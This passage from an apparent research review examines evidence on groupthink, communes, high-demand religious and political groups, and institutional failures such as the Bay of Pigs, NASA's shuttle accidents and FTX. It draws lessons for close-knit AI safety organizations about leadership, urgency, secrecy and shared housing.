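Surprisingly, the groups in the second row found the right candidate more often than groups that started out unanimous, even though none of their members favored that candidate at the start and so no one could win the others over. Disagreement kept them talking. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in unanimous groups. Members of one unanimous group stopped once they learned that they all preferred the same candidate, without mentioning any facts.

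The 26% success rate for groups with wrong dissenters is less secure than the 62% rate for groups with a dissenter who was right. Of the groups with wrong dissenters, 12 of 46 succeeded, compared with 2 of 28 unanimous groups, a difference that just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experimenters also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the preferences people had. Groups with a dissenter who was right still failed 38% of the time.

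If this holds outside the laboratory, Iannaccone's point about who leaves a demanding group is more worrying. A group whose skeptics have all quit would resemble the groups in the top row of the table, which had short discussions and nearly always made the wrong choice.

### Directive leaders matter more than friendship

Janis thought that cohesion, the members' attachment to one another and to the group, was the most important condition for groupthink. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory tests of the theory and found little support for this claim. The evidence that directive leaders do harm was much more consistent.

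In an early test, Flowers (1977) formed some groups of friends and some of strangers. A trained confederate led each group, either directing the discussion or leaving it open. Groups with directive leaders suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but friendship among members made no difference to either.

Leana (1985) compared students who had already worked together on class projects with students who had not, and varied whether the leader was directive or encouraged everyone to take part. Groups with directive leaders again considered fewer solutions, and when the leader stated a preference early, members tended to go along with it. In private, though, they agreed with the chosen solution less than members of the other groups did, which a secret ballot would have revealed. Members of groups without a shared history held back their views more, contrary to what Janis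 predicted about cohesion.

In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster than groups whose leaders did not. The experimenters also formed some groups from people who tended to conform. They expected these groups to be more vulnerable to groupthink but found no such effect. As in Bern, what happened during the discussion seems to have mattered more than most of the traits the experimenters could measure in the participants.

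Esser reports a study by Moorhead and Montanari (1986) in which leaders emerged without intervention from the researchers. Leaders who pushed a solution discouraged dissent, as expected, but their groups considered more alternatives, contrary to what Flowers and Leana found.

Some forms of cohesion may still be dangerous. Esser describes a meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but a hint that larger groups held together by personal liking made worse ones. Commitment to the task and pride in the group did not show the same pattern. In an AI safety group, colleagues who are committed to the work can also be friends or couples.

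Experimenters have also used weak methods to create cohesion, such as telling strangers that their personalities match or having them wear a group label, so their results don't establish that years of shared work and friendship do no harm. Still, when Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded the histories of ten real government decisions, they also found that faulty procedures predicted groupthink and cohesion did not. Janis was probably right about leaders who announce their preference early and wrong to treat cohesion as the main cause. This is fairly good news for a close-knit organization, because having the leader speak last is easier than making the group less close.

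### Working against the clock

The best-known experiment on hurry tested people individually, not in groups. Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students across the Princeton campus to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The share who offered some help was 63% among those who thought they had time to spare, 45% among those who were just on time and 10% among those who believed they were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference to whether they helped.

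The study divided only 40 students among three levels of hurry, so each percentage comes from a small group and the exact figures are unreliable. Darley and Batson thought the hurried students were torn between two duties rather than callous, because somebody was waiting for them. The same could happen to a researcher who notices that a colleague is in trouble, or that a result looks odd, while rushing to finish work that the whole group is counting on.

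The psychologist Arie Kruglanski uses the term "need for closure" for the wish to have any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. To test how deadlines affect the treatment of dissenters, Kruglanski and Webster (1991) planted one in groups that had a decision to make. Members turned against the dissenter more strongly when the objection came close to the deadline than when it came early. Loud noise, which also makes people want to finish, had a similar effect.

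An ordinary committee is only occasionally near a deadline, but a group that believes dangerous AI is a few years away may feel near one all the time, which would leave no good time to object. This extrapolates from sessions that lasted about an hour, but it is the most direct way these experiments suggest that urgency could lead to bad judgment.

It is less clear whether hurried groups make worse decisions overall. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau, who have run several experiments on groups under time pressure, argue that hurry narrows a group's attention to whatever looks most important. This helps if the group is looking at the right things and has been wasting time on others, but it hurts in a hidden profile, where the facts that look most important are misleading. Yet a meta-analysis of 45 comparisons found that groups with less than 30 minutes to talk relied less on shared facts than groups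 with more time. Tetlock and colleagues also found no sign that a stressful situation made groupthink more likely in the historical cases they studied.

Fear of looking foolish may do more damage than lack of time. In experiments that Esser reviews, Turner and colleagues (1992) told some groups that they would be videotaped and that instructors would show the tape to training classes if the group did badly. Threatened groups made poor decisions when they were also cohesive, although groups with neither threat nor cohesion did badly too. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had a ready excuse for failure. People who have told their friends and donors that they are working to save the world would be deeply embarrassed to fail, and they have no such excuse.

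### How far the results carry over

Most of these participants were students with little at stake. In the pilot experiment, they received nine euros and a chance to win a music voucher. Many were also strangers to each other. Friends might put more pressure on a dissenter than strangers do, or they might forgive dissent more easily. Franzen and Mader leave the question open, but Leana's result suggests that friends are more forgiving.

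The tasks also had correct answers, and participants often knew that they did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that one candidate was clearly the best. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery, with some groups believing they had enough clues to solve it and others believing they did not. When the important clues were scattered among the members, the groups that thought the case was solvable found the culprit more often. People arguing about how a future AI system will behave are more like the groups that thought they lacked evidence, so the usual experiments may overstate how well group discussion would work in AI safety.

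In other ways, the experiments make group judgment look worse than it would be in a real organization. The pilot groups had to discuss the candidates from memory because the experimenters had collected the information sheets, and none of the groups in these experiments had a second meeting. A real organization can look things up, sleep on a decision, call someone who knows more, or return to the question a month later.

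Of the four conditions, laboratory experiments are most informative about leadership, but they have tested only directive leaders. A confederate given authority for an hour can push a group toward a solution but cannot gain followers who believe the confederate has exceptional gifts. The experiments on urgency used deadlines of minutes and the risk of embarrassment, and none made participants believe that everyone might die if the group failed.

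Researchers have studied secrecy much less. The closest experiments use hidden profiles, in which members start with different information and are free to share it but fail to. Under strict compartmentalization, they would not be allowed to share it. X, Y and Z would then vote for B every time, and only someone with access to all eleven facts could discover the mistake. Esser found only one laboratory study of groups cut off from outsiders, by Moorhead and Montanari. Those groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which is hard to reconcile with Janis's description of an isolated, overconfident group.

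No experiment in this literature tests shared housing. The evidence about that has to come from people who chose to live that way.

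## Studies of communes and high-demand religious and political groups

Historians know of hundreds of American communes, whose members choose to live together and often give up property and privacy to do so. Researchers can compare the communes that lasted with those that fell apart to see which practices are associated with survival. These comparisons can't show how living together affects people, because every commune has shared housing.

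### What keeps a commune together

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 communes founded in the United States between 1780 and 1860. She called a commune successful if it lasted at least 25 years, and nine did. *The Value of Community* (2017), an article for people who live in such communities, questions this standard. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), Kanter had already sorted the practices that bind members to a group into three kinds, with two processes behind each.

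| What members commit to | Processes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the group | Sacrifice and investment | Giving up alcohol; handing over property that leavers can't get back |
| The other members | Renunciation and communion | Loosening ties with outsiders; sharing work and meals |
| The group's authority | Mortification and surrender | Confessing faults in public; obeying the leader |

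Kanter counted both celibacy and free love as renunciation, because both stop a couple from putting each other ahead of the group. In general, communes that lasted used more such practices than communes that did not.

However, the practices may not have caused the communes to survive, because a commune that lasts longer has more time to adopt rules. If a rule had no effect on survival and each commune had a 3% chance of adopting it in any year, about 53% of communes would have it after 25 years, compared with 11% after four years. The rule would then seem to help communes last.

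In 2003 the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler tested whether burdensome rules help communes last, using a larger sample of 83 nineteenth-century communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They counted how many sacrifices each commune required, such as fasting, wearing a uniform or giving up tobacco. Religious communes with more of these rules lasted longer, but secular communes with more rules did not. This fits poorly with Iannaccone's club model, in which burdensome rules should drive out free-riders in religious and secular groups alike. Sosis argues that believers treat a sacred rule as beyond argument, whereas members of a secular commune can ask what a rule is for and resent it if the answer is poor.

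Most AI safety groups are secular, so harsh demands might drive members away without holding the rest together. But religion may matter less to a group's survival today. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, analyzed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Survival depended on a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land. Earlier researchers had mostly compared religious and secular communes without adjusting for such differences, which can make religion seem to affect survival when the cause is land or size.

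All three studies measure how long a group lasts, which is a poor guide to how good its members' judgment is. Heaven's Gate survived for more than twenty years and fell only a few years short of Kanter's standard for success. A commune that tries an idea for three years, finds it doesn't work and disbands would count as a failure, although its members corrected their error. Some practices that help a group last probably also make its mistakes harder to correct. For example, members who have handed over their savings have a strong reason not to conclude that the whole project is a mistake.

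Frequent criticism inside a group doesn't mean that the group is looking for errors. At Oneida, a New York commune that Kanter classed as successful, members regularly sat through sessions in which the others told them their faults. This was criticism of a person's character, and a group can do a great deal of it without ever discussing whether the leader's plan is any good.

### Who joins, who stays and the dispute over brainwashing

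In the 1970s many parents in the United States and Britain feared that new religious movements were taking over their children's minds. They worried most about the Unification Church. Its members believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah, and they married partners he chose for them. Critics accused the church of brainwashing, a word Americans had learned in the 1950s from reports of Chinese attempts to remake prisoners' beliefs.

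In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, the British sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls how she got an unusual chance to study the church. A member named Matthew came looking for her at the London School of Economics because he was worried that another sociologist was about to give a conference paper about the church based only on press reports and the word of one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the sociologist had little alternative, because the church did not let researchers in. Matthew asked whether she would do a study if it did.

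Barker spent about two years getting acceptable terms for studying the church. She had her own funding and a complete list of British members, so she could choose interviewees at random instead of meeting whomever the church put forward. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups, and lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time.

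Barker's best-known evidence is a count of about 1,000 people who went to the church's introductory workshops in 1979. Recruiters never left guests alone and paid them lavish compliments. But according to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), only 10% of guests joined for more than a week, and only 4% were full-time members two years later. More than half of those who joined had left within two years. These figures suggest that the workshops could not override most guests' will, even though all the guests had been interested enough to come.

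Critics of the church thought the same numbers showed that its recruitment was remarkably effective compared with the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings. A workshop turned 4% of its guests into full-time missionaries, while about 1% of Graham's audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and they then went home to their families and jobs. Critics also pointed out that recruiters in the San Francisco Bay Area often hid which organization they belonged to, so a person could choose freely but on false information. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that the debate had wrongly focused on recruitment, because brainwashing was a way to keep members rather than to get them.

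Barker's count is strong evidence against irresistible recruitment. It is much weaker evidence about someone who has spent five years inside, has no savings and knows nobody outside the group. It also suggests that a group can end up with few doubters because most of them never join, as well as because rising demands drive them out.

### A party that expelled its leader

Lalich's idea of bounded choice is about members who stay, and she was once one herself. Before she became a sociologist, she spent years in the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist-Leninist group in San Francisco led by Marlene Dixon, a former sociology professor. Lalich belonged to its inner circle. To develop her theory, she compared the party with Heaven's Gate, using documents and interviews.

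Applewhite's followers were waiting for a spaceship, while the party grew out of radical feminism and was working for a revolution. Yet both groups had a leader whom members felt unable to contradict and a doctrine that seemed to explain everything, and both took over nearly all of their members' time, so a group can develop these traits without supernatural beliefs.

They ended differently, however. In the mid-1980s, while Dixon was abroad, party members met to talk openly about life in the organization, and voted to expel her and dissolve the party. What had changed was that the leader was absent and members could hear what their comrades thought, not that any outside event had refuted Marxism.

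The speed of the collapse once members met without the leader suggests that many had been keeping doubts to themselves for years, as Janis would have expected. This fits less well with Lalich's own account, in which committed members can hardly form such doubts. Perhaps both are partly right, and members felt a vague discomfort that became a definite opinion only when somebody else said it aloud.

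### The flood that did not come

The most famous study of a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her in messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, pretending to believe.

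No saucer came, and in the early hours of December 21 Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, committed believers who had one another's support then became more convinced than ever, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began to seek converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and they often relieve it by explaining the conflict away.

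Thomas Kelly (2025), an independent scholar, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* and concluded that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* were false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and her most important follower, sent announcements to publishers, and a magazine printed two of them. The researchers' notes from before December 21 describe Laughead and others making a "vigorous attempt to sell" the prophecy to five teenage boys.

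The researchers also interfered just as the prophecy failed. Martin's group thought that Riecken was spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers didn't arrive, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be struggling with his faith and asked for help, so Laughead explained at length why he still believed. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up and began writing the message that explained away the failure. So the book's main example of believers explaining away a failure came after a researcher had rejected one explanation and cheered the group up enough to produce another.

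The new faith did not last either. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruiting, and the group soon dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on channeling messages for decades but never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Not everyone thinks the damage is as great as Kelly does. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief for *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the focus on recruiting was a bit narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the failure. Kelly answers that a general belief in UFOs is not the belief that failed. Gulyas shared the concern about ethics. The psychologists and their observers made up about a third of the group, so it is hard to say what Martin's real followers would have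 done on their own.

The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one case. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point to thousands of later experiments and note that Festinger never predicted that stronger belief would last forever. Some of those experiments are also disputed. In a 2024 replication across many laboratories, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved toward the essay's position, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that people with more choice about writing the essay will move further, but they did not. The Harmon-Joneses reply that the participants given less choice felt fairly free too.

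Some of Martin's followers did explain away an obvious failure for several days, as Kelly accepts, but *When Prophecy Fails* gives no good evidence that belief outlasts a clear failure for long. Laughead had just lost his job over his preaching when he told Riecken, "I can't afford to doubt." His speech is still believable as a description of what it is like to have given up too much.

Other groups also seem to do badly when a prophecy fails. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly reviewed the published cases and found that the most common outcome was the end of the group. Scholars had thought otherwise partly because groups that survive are easier to find and study. Groups that based their prediction on a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations. Weber's claim that a failing leader loses authority therefore looks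 stronger than it would from Heaven's Gate alone.

A failed prediction can correct a group only if the prediction was definite enough to fail. Martin named a specific day, and the failure of her prediction ended her group. A 60% chance of dangerous AI by 2035 is a more sensible kind of forecast, but no single day will prove it wrong. A group that forecasts this way has to write down many predictions about nearer events and score them, or it will never face a similarly clear failure.

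### How Aum Shinrikyo got in its own way

Failure can also go unreported inside a group, even when the work gives quick, clear feedback. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a multi-year study of the group's weapons programs, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

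Aum had money and scientifically trained members, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, could order them to work on whatever he liked. But he gave important technical jobs to people he trusted, who were not always the most capable. Aum kept the programs secret from most members, so the people in charge could not ask more skilled colleagues to help or check the work. Subordinates who feared Asahara had good reason to hide bad news from him. A Lawfare commentary on the study calls secrecy and hierarchy self-limiting because they sometimes kept the group from using materials it could easily obtain.

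Danzig's team had no similar but open organization to compare Aum with, and some of the failures would probably have happened anyway, because the work was difficult and, being illegal, had to be secret. The same obedience also kept the programs going after repeated failures, so a closed hierarchy can be bad at its work and still be dangerous. Aum's murderous aims don't show what motivates other secretive groups, but appointing people for loyalty and making them afraid to report problems would damage technical work anywhere.

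### Why the famous cases can mislead

Researchers seldom study high-demand groups that end quietly, and even surveys of many groups can overrepresent one of them. Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and their colleagues surveyed former members of 48 groups, but 44% of the respondents came from the Unification Church. Much of what people believe about cults may therefore describe the Unification Church of the 1970s. This is less of a problem in the commune studies, although they may miss communes that broke up quickly and left no records.

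Leaving also changes how people tell their story. A former member has to explain to friends, and perhaps to a new employer, why a sensible person spent years in a group that now looks absurd. "They manipulated me" is an easier answer than "I liked it there", and it may also be true. Current members have a reason to hide unhappiness, since admitting it raises the question of why they stay. Barker's random sample kept her from hearing only the angriest former members, but it could not correct for members who would speak frankly only after they left. Lalich knew things about her party that no visitor could have learned, but she also had to make sense of her own years there. Interviewing the same people before and after they leave would help separate what happened from how they later saw it.

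Many former members and worried relatives turn to checklists of warning signs. The best-known source for these lists is a set of eight features of "thought reform" that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published in 1961, after interviewing 40 people who had been through Chinese indoctrination programs. They include control of communication, a demand for purity and the placing of doctrine above personal experience. Later authors have adapted them to religious groups, therapy groups and companies. The lists can help people name what bothers them, but few researchers have tested how well they distinguish harmful groups from merely demanding ones.

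To test whether a checklist predicts harm, someone would have to use it to score a mix of groups without knowing how they turned out, and then see which ones harmed their members. The mix would have to include monasteries, army units and startups that worked everyone hard but did them no lasting damage. Otherwise the checklist can look accurate just because its author wrote it with known disasters in mind.

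Even a fairly good checklist would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 demanding groups seriously harm their members, and that a checklist flags 90% of those groups and 30% of the others. It would flag 45 harmful groups and 285 others. A member whose group matched the checklist would have reason to look more closely, but about six in seven matching groups would not be seriously harming their members.

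## Inquiries into failures in government, spaceflight and finance

Official investigators can demand memos written before a disaster, when the writers did not yet know the outcome, and can question reluctant people under oath, whereas a sociologist studying a commune depends on what its members are willing to share. The evidence investigators obtain sometimes contradicts the account of events behind a theory, as it partly did for Janis's leading example.

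### Second thoughts about the Bay of Pigs

Janis drew heavily on Schlesinger's memoir for his account of the invasion. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, had written a scathing report in 1961, but Janis could not read it. According to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtains declassified documents, the CIA's director burned most of the 20 copies, and the agency did not declassify the report until the late 1990s.

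Kirkpatrick found that the CIA's Bay of Pigs plan depended on an unchecked estimate that landing some 1,500 Cuban exiles to fight Castro's army would set off an uprising. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) explains that the estimate came from analysts inside the team planning the invasion, who had become too absorbed in the plan to judge it objectively. Another intelligence section in the same branch did not know about the invasion plan and could not see all the sources. Kirkpatrick's team found no intelligence showing that anyone in Cuba could have led a revolt.

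Janis knew that Kennedy raised more doubts than anyone else, and blamed him for letting the CIA's representatives answer each one unchallenged. Kirkpatrick's findings suggest that few people in the room could have challenged them. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) describes a meeting on March 29 at which Kennedy asked Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, whether Cubans would side with the exiles. Bissell said that a quarter of them would actively do so. No intelligence supported this figure, but even more outspoken advisers would have had no way to find that out.

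Warnings from better-informed people weakened before they reached Kennedy. A committee under General David Gray gave a somewhat pessimistic review of the plan to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Kennedy that it had a "fair chance". Gray later said that the committee had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good", but the new administration took it as approval. Three officers who visited the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15 and warned that the landing would fail without surprise. The Chiefs' next report was still fairly optimistic. When Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous landing site, nobody pointed out to him that the new one was surrounded by swamps and was 80 miles from the mountains where the exiles were supposed to hide if the landing failed.

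Deadlines also made the plan hard to stop. Guatemala wanted the exiles gone by the end of April, the rainy season was about to interrupt their training, and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, warned Kennedy of a "disposal problem", because if the exiles went to the United States instead, they would tell everyone what they had been doing. The CIA had created this problem by recruiting them. A project can create its own urgency in this way, as each step makes stopping more awkward.

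The historian Gleijeses (1995) interviewed participants, read newly declassified files, and concluded that the CIA and the White House had misunderstood each other. CIA officials assumed that Kennedy would send American troops if the exiles were about to lose. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the exiles could escape and become guerrillas. These mistaken assumptions gave each side a reason not to worry much about failure.

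The organizational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision in 1998, using declassified documents, oral histories and later memoirs. He concluded that Janis had exaggerated the advisers' wish to preserve their unity and paid too little attention to politics. Kennedy judged his options largely by how much they could hurt him politically, and Dulles had asked him whether he would be "any less anti-Communist than Eisenhower", who had supported the project. Turner and Pratkanis present these political concerns as another possible motive for groupthink, so Kramer's argument need not mean abandoning the theory.

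Some of Janis's details also look doubtful now. Janis wrote that Robert Kennedy had been constantly informed about the plan, but Kennedy remembered hearing about it only the week before the landing. The president did skip Schlesinger when asking for votes, but he also skipped several other junior officials, and he asked for Schlesinger's opinion privately afterwards. The administration was less than three months old, which left little time for its members to develop deep loyalty to one another.

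Janis was right that people kept quiet. Nobody voted against the plan at that meeting, though several of the men there later said they had serious doubts. A later analysis that Esser reviews classified the case as compliance, meaning that advisers agreed in public without being convinced in private.

### Comparing many decisions

Tetlock and colleagues used historians' accounts to study ten government decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted groupthink but cohesion did not. For each decision, they sorted a fixed set of statements by how well each one described the group as portrayed in a book or article. They then compared the resulting profiles with ideal types, including groupthink and careful decision-making. The profiles matched Janis's classification of his seven original cases. The British cabinet's appeasement of Hitler also resembled groupthink, but two American rescue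 missions that Janis had suspected of it did not.

The historians knew which decisions had ended badly, though, and may have described the meetings behind them more harshly. A study of 19 international crises, which Janis co-wrote, has the same problem. It found worse outcomes for the United States when the decision process had more defects.

*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to seven large American companies, each at a time of success and a time of failure. Comparing each company with itself controls for many differences between firms. Failing teams resembled Janis's picture of groupthink and successful teams his picture of careful judgment, but the match was far from perfect. Successful teams were cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders, while some unsuccessful ones argued so much that they split into factions.

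Success may have produced some of the cohesion, since people tend to get along better when they are winning. The strong leaders are still harder to reconcile with the laboratory experiments, in which directive leaders usually did harm. *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making* (Peterson, 1997) argues that such leadership can be "both virtue and vice". A leader can be directive by insisting that the group hear every option, or by announcing the answer at the start.

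### How NASA got used to danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued on a conference call that the O-rings might not seal in cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers.

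*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996), based on a ten-year study, disputes the widely held view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. O-rings had first eroded on the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow any erosion. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and accepted it. When the damage recurred, they had a precedent for accepting it, and over the years they came to regard it as normal. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and people who had followed every procedure felt sure that they had done all they could.

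Each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was harmless. But even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle program would have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger was lost without losing a crew.

The engineers on the call also had trouble making their case because they concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made the comparison they needed by adding the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. The coldest of these had been at 53°F, and Challenger's O-rings were at about 30°F. Judging shared housing only by the groups that failed would leave out the same kind of comparison.

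The commission also found that NASA had asked Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that launching was safe. Under that rule, an engineer with a serious but uncertain worry will lose the argument even if everyone listens respectfully.

In a later chapter for a history published by NASA (2006), Vaughan argues that schedule pressure had its main effect long before the call. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it had promised more flights than its budget could support, and it did not make time to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

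In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and damaged the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. Foam had hit shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blames NASA's culture as much as the foam.

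This time the pressure came from what the board called an artificial deadline for delivering a part of the International Space Station. After foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers allowed the next flights to go ahead before engineers had finished explaining the problem. Calling the foam a danger could have grounded the shuttles and made NASA miss the deadline.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried three times to get images of the damaged wing and failed. One of them wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. The manager who chaired the mission team said afterwards that she had tried to find out who needed the images and that nobody had come forward. Encouraging engineers to speak up might have helped Columbia's crew more than Challenger's, because Thiokol's engineers had spoken up before the Challenger launch and been overruled.

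After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission recommended that NASA create a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at each space center continued to report to the center's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that safety staff had again failed to speak up.

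The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker confirmation than it looks, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents.

### What secrecy costs and what it protects

The CIA kept the invasion plan from analysts who could have checked it, but failed to keep it from Castro. According to the National Security Archive, four months before the landing Cuban agents reported on the exiles' training in Guatemala and counted about 48 bombers. Burning copies of Kirkpatrick's report was a different kind of secrecy, which protected the agency from its critics. The CIA's deputy director feared that the report would become a weapon against the agency in "unfriendly hands".

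A US commission on government secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997 that officials classified far too much. It described secrecy as a form of regulation, unusual in that the people it affects may not know it exists. The commission accepted that some secrets need strong protection, and thought they would be safer if there were fewer of them, because officials stop respecting classification when it is overused.

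Moynihan's favorite example also concerned Cuba. In 1960 a private research institute published a survey of Cubans in the cities, which found that most supported Castro. That made an uprising unlikely. Moynihan thought that officials who value secret information can overlook better information that is public. Nobody knows whether the survey would have changed Kennedy's mind.

The economist Daniel Gross measured some of the harms of secrecy in a study of American patents. During the Second World War, the government put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or seeking patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could see what had happened to the inventions and to later work in the same fields.

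Gross found that the orders held back commercial use of the secret inventions and later inventions that would have built on them. Companies also moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government wanted. Patent data cannot measure how many lives the orders saved by keeping inventions from Germany and Japan, and they provide little evidence about mistakes that outsiders might have caught. The study is better evidence that secrecy slows a field than that it worsens people's judgment.

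### FTX

The failure closest to AI safety was that of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' money while they traded. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who said he would give most of his fortune away. FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, became a major funder of AI safety in 2022. By the middle of that year it had committed about $130 million to AI safety and other causes.

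That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. At his 2023 trial in New York, Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried appealed.

Much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he had changed the exchange's software on Bankman-Fried's instructions so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she prepared seven versions of its balance sheet for a lender and that Bankman-Fried chose a misleading one. Wang, Ellison and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, had all pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences, which gave them a reason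 to blame Bankman-Fried. But prosecutors also had computer code, messages and financial records.

All four lived for a time in a penthouse in the Bahamas with several colleagues, and Bankman-Fried and Ellison had been a couple. Singh testified that he learned the size of Alameda's debt in September 2022 and confronted Bankman-Fried on the balcony. He thought about leaving but stayed because he feared his departure would bring the company down. A member of one of Coser's greedy institutions would face a similar choice, with job, home and friends at stake, but an executive who lived alone might also have stayed for fear of bringing down the company.

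Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his ethics, which required only the greatest total benefit. He was also willing to take extreme risks. In a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to play it repeatedly. After ten rounds, the expected value would be 22% higher, but the chance that anything still existed would be about 1 in 840. FTX's customers had not agreed to gambles like this and would not have shared the winnings.

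FTX had few controls that could have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier overseen Enron's liquidation, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Staff asked for payments in a chat program, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Ray's team reported that FTX fired one of its lawyers soon after the lawyer raised concerns about Alameda. Robert Cleary, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2024 that FTX had paid about $25 million to settle with whistleblowers.

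Some of the earliest warnings came from inside effective altruism. Several senior people left Alameda in 2018, including Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder, who later cited concerns about risk management and business ethics. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of those who left had warned leaders of the movement, including the philosopher William MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. MacAskill later advised the Future Fund. After the collapse, he wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, who had betrayed him if the reports of lying and misused funds were true. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organizations, hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud.

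Ordinary fraud explains most of Bankman-Fried's crime. A person with access to other people's money used it, hid the shortfall and hoped to replace it later. Bernard Madoff deceived investors for decades without shared housing or a mission to save humanity, and the brokerage MF Global used its customers' money to cover its own needs in 2011. Any fraud needs secrecy. The talk about ethics may also have been an excuse, and Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong.

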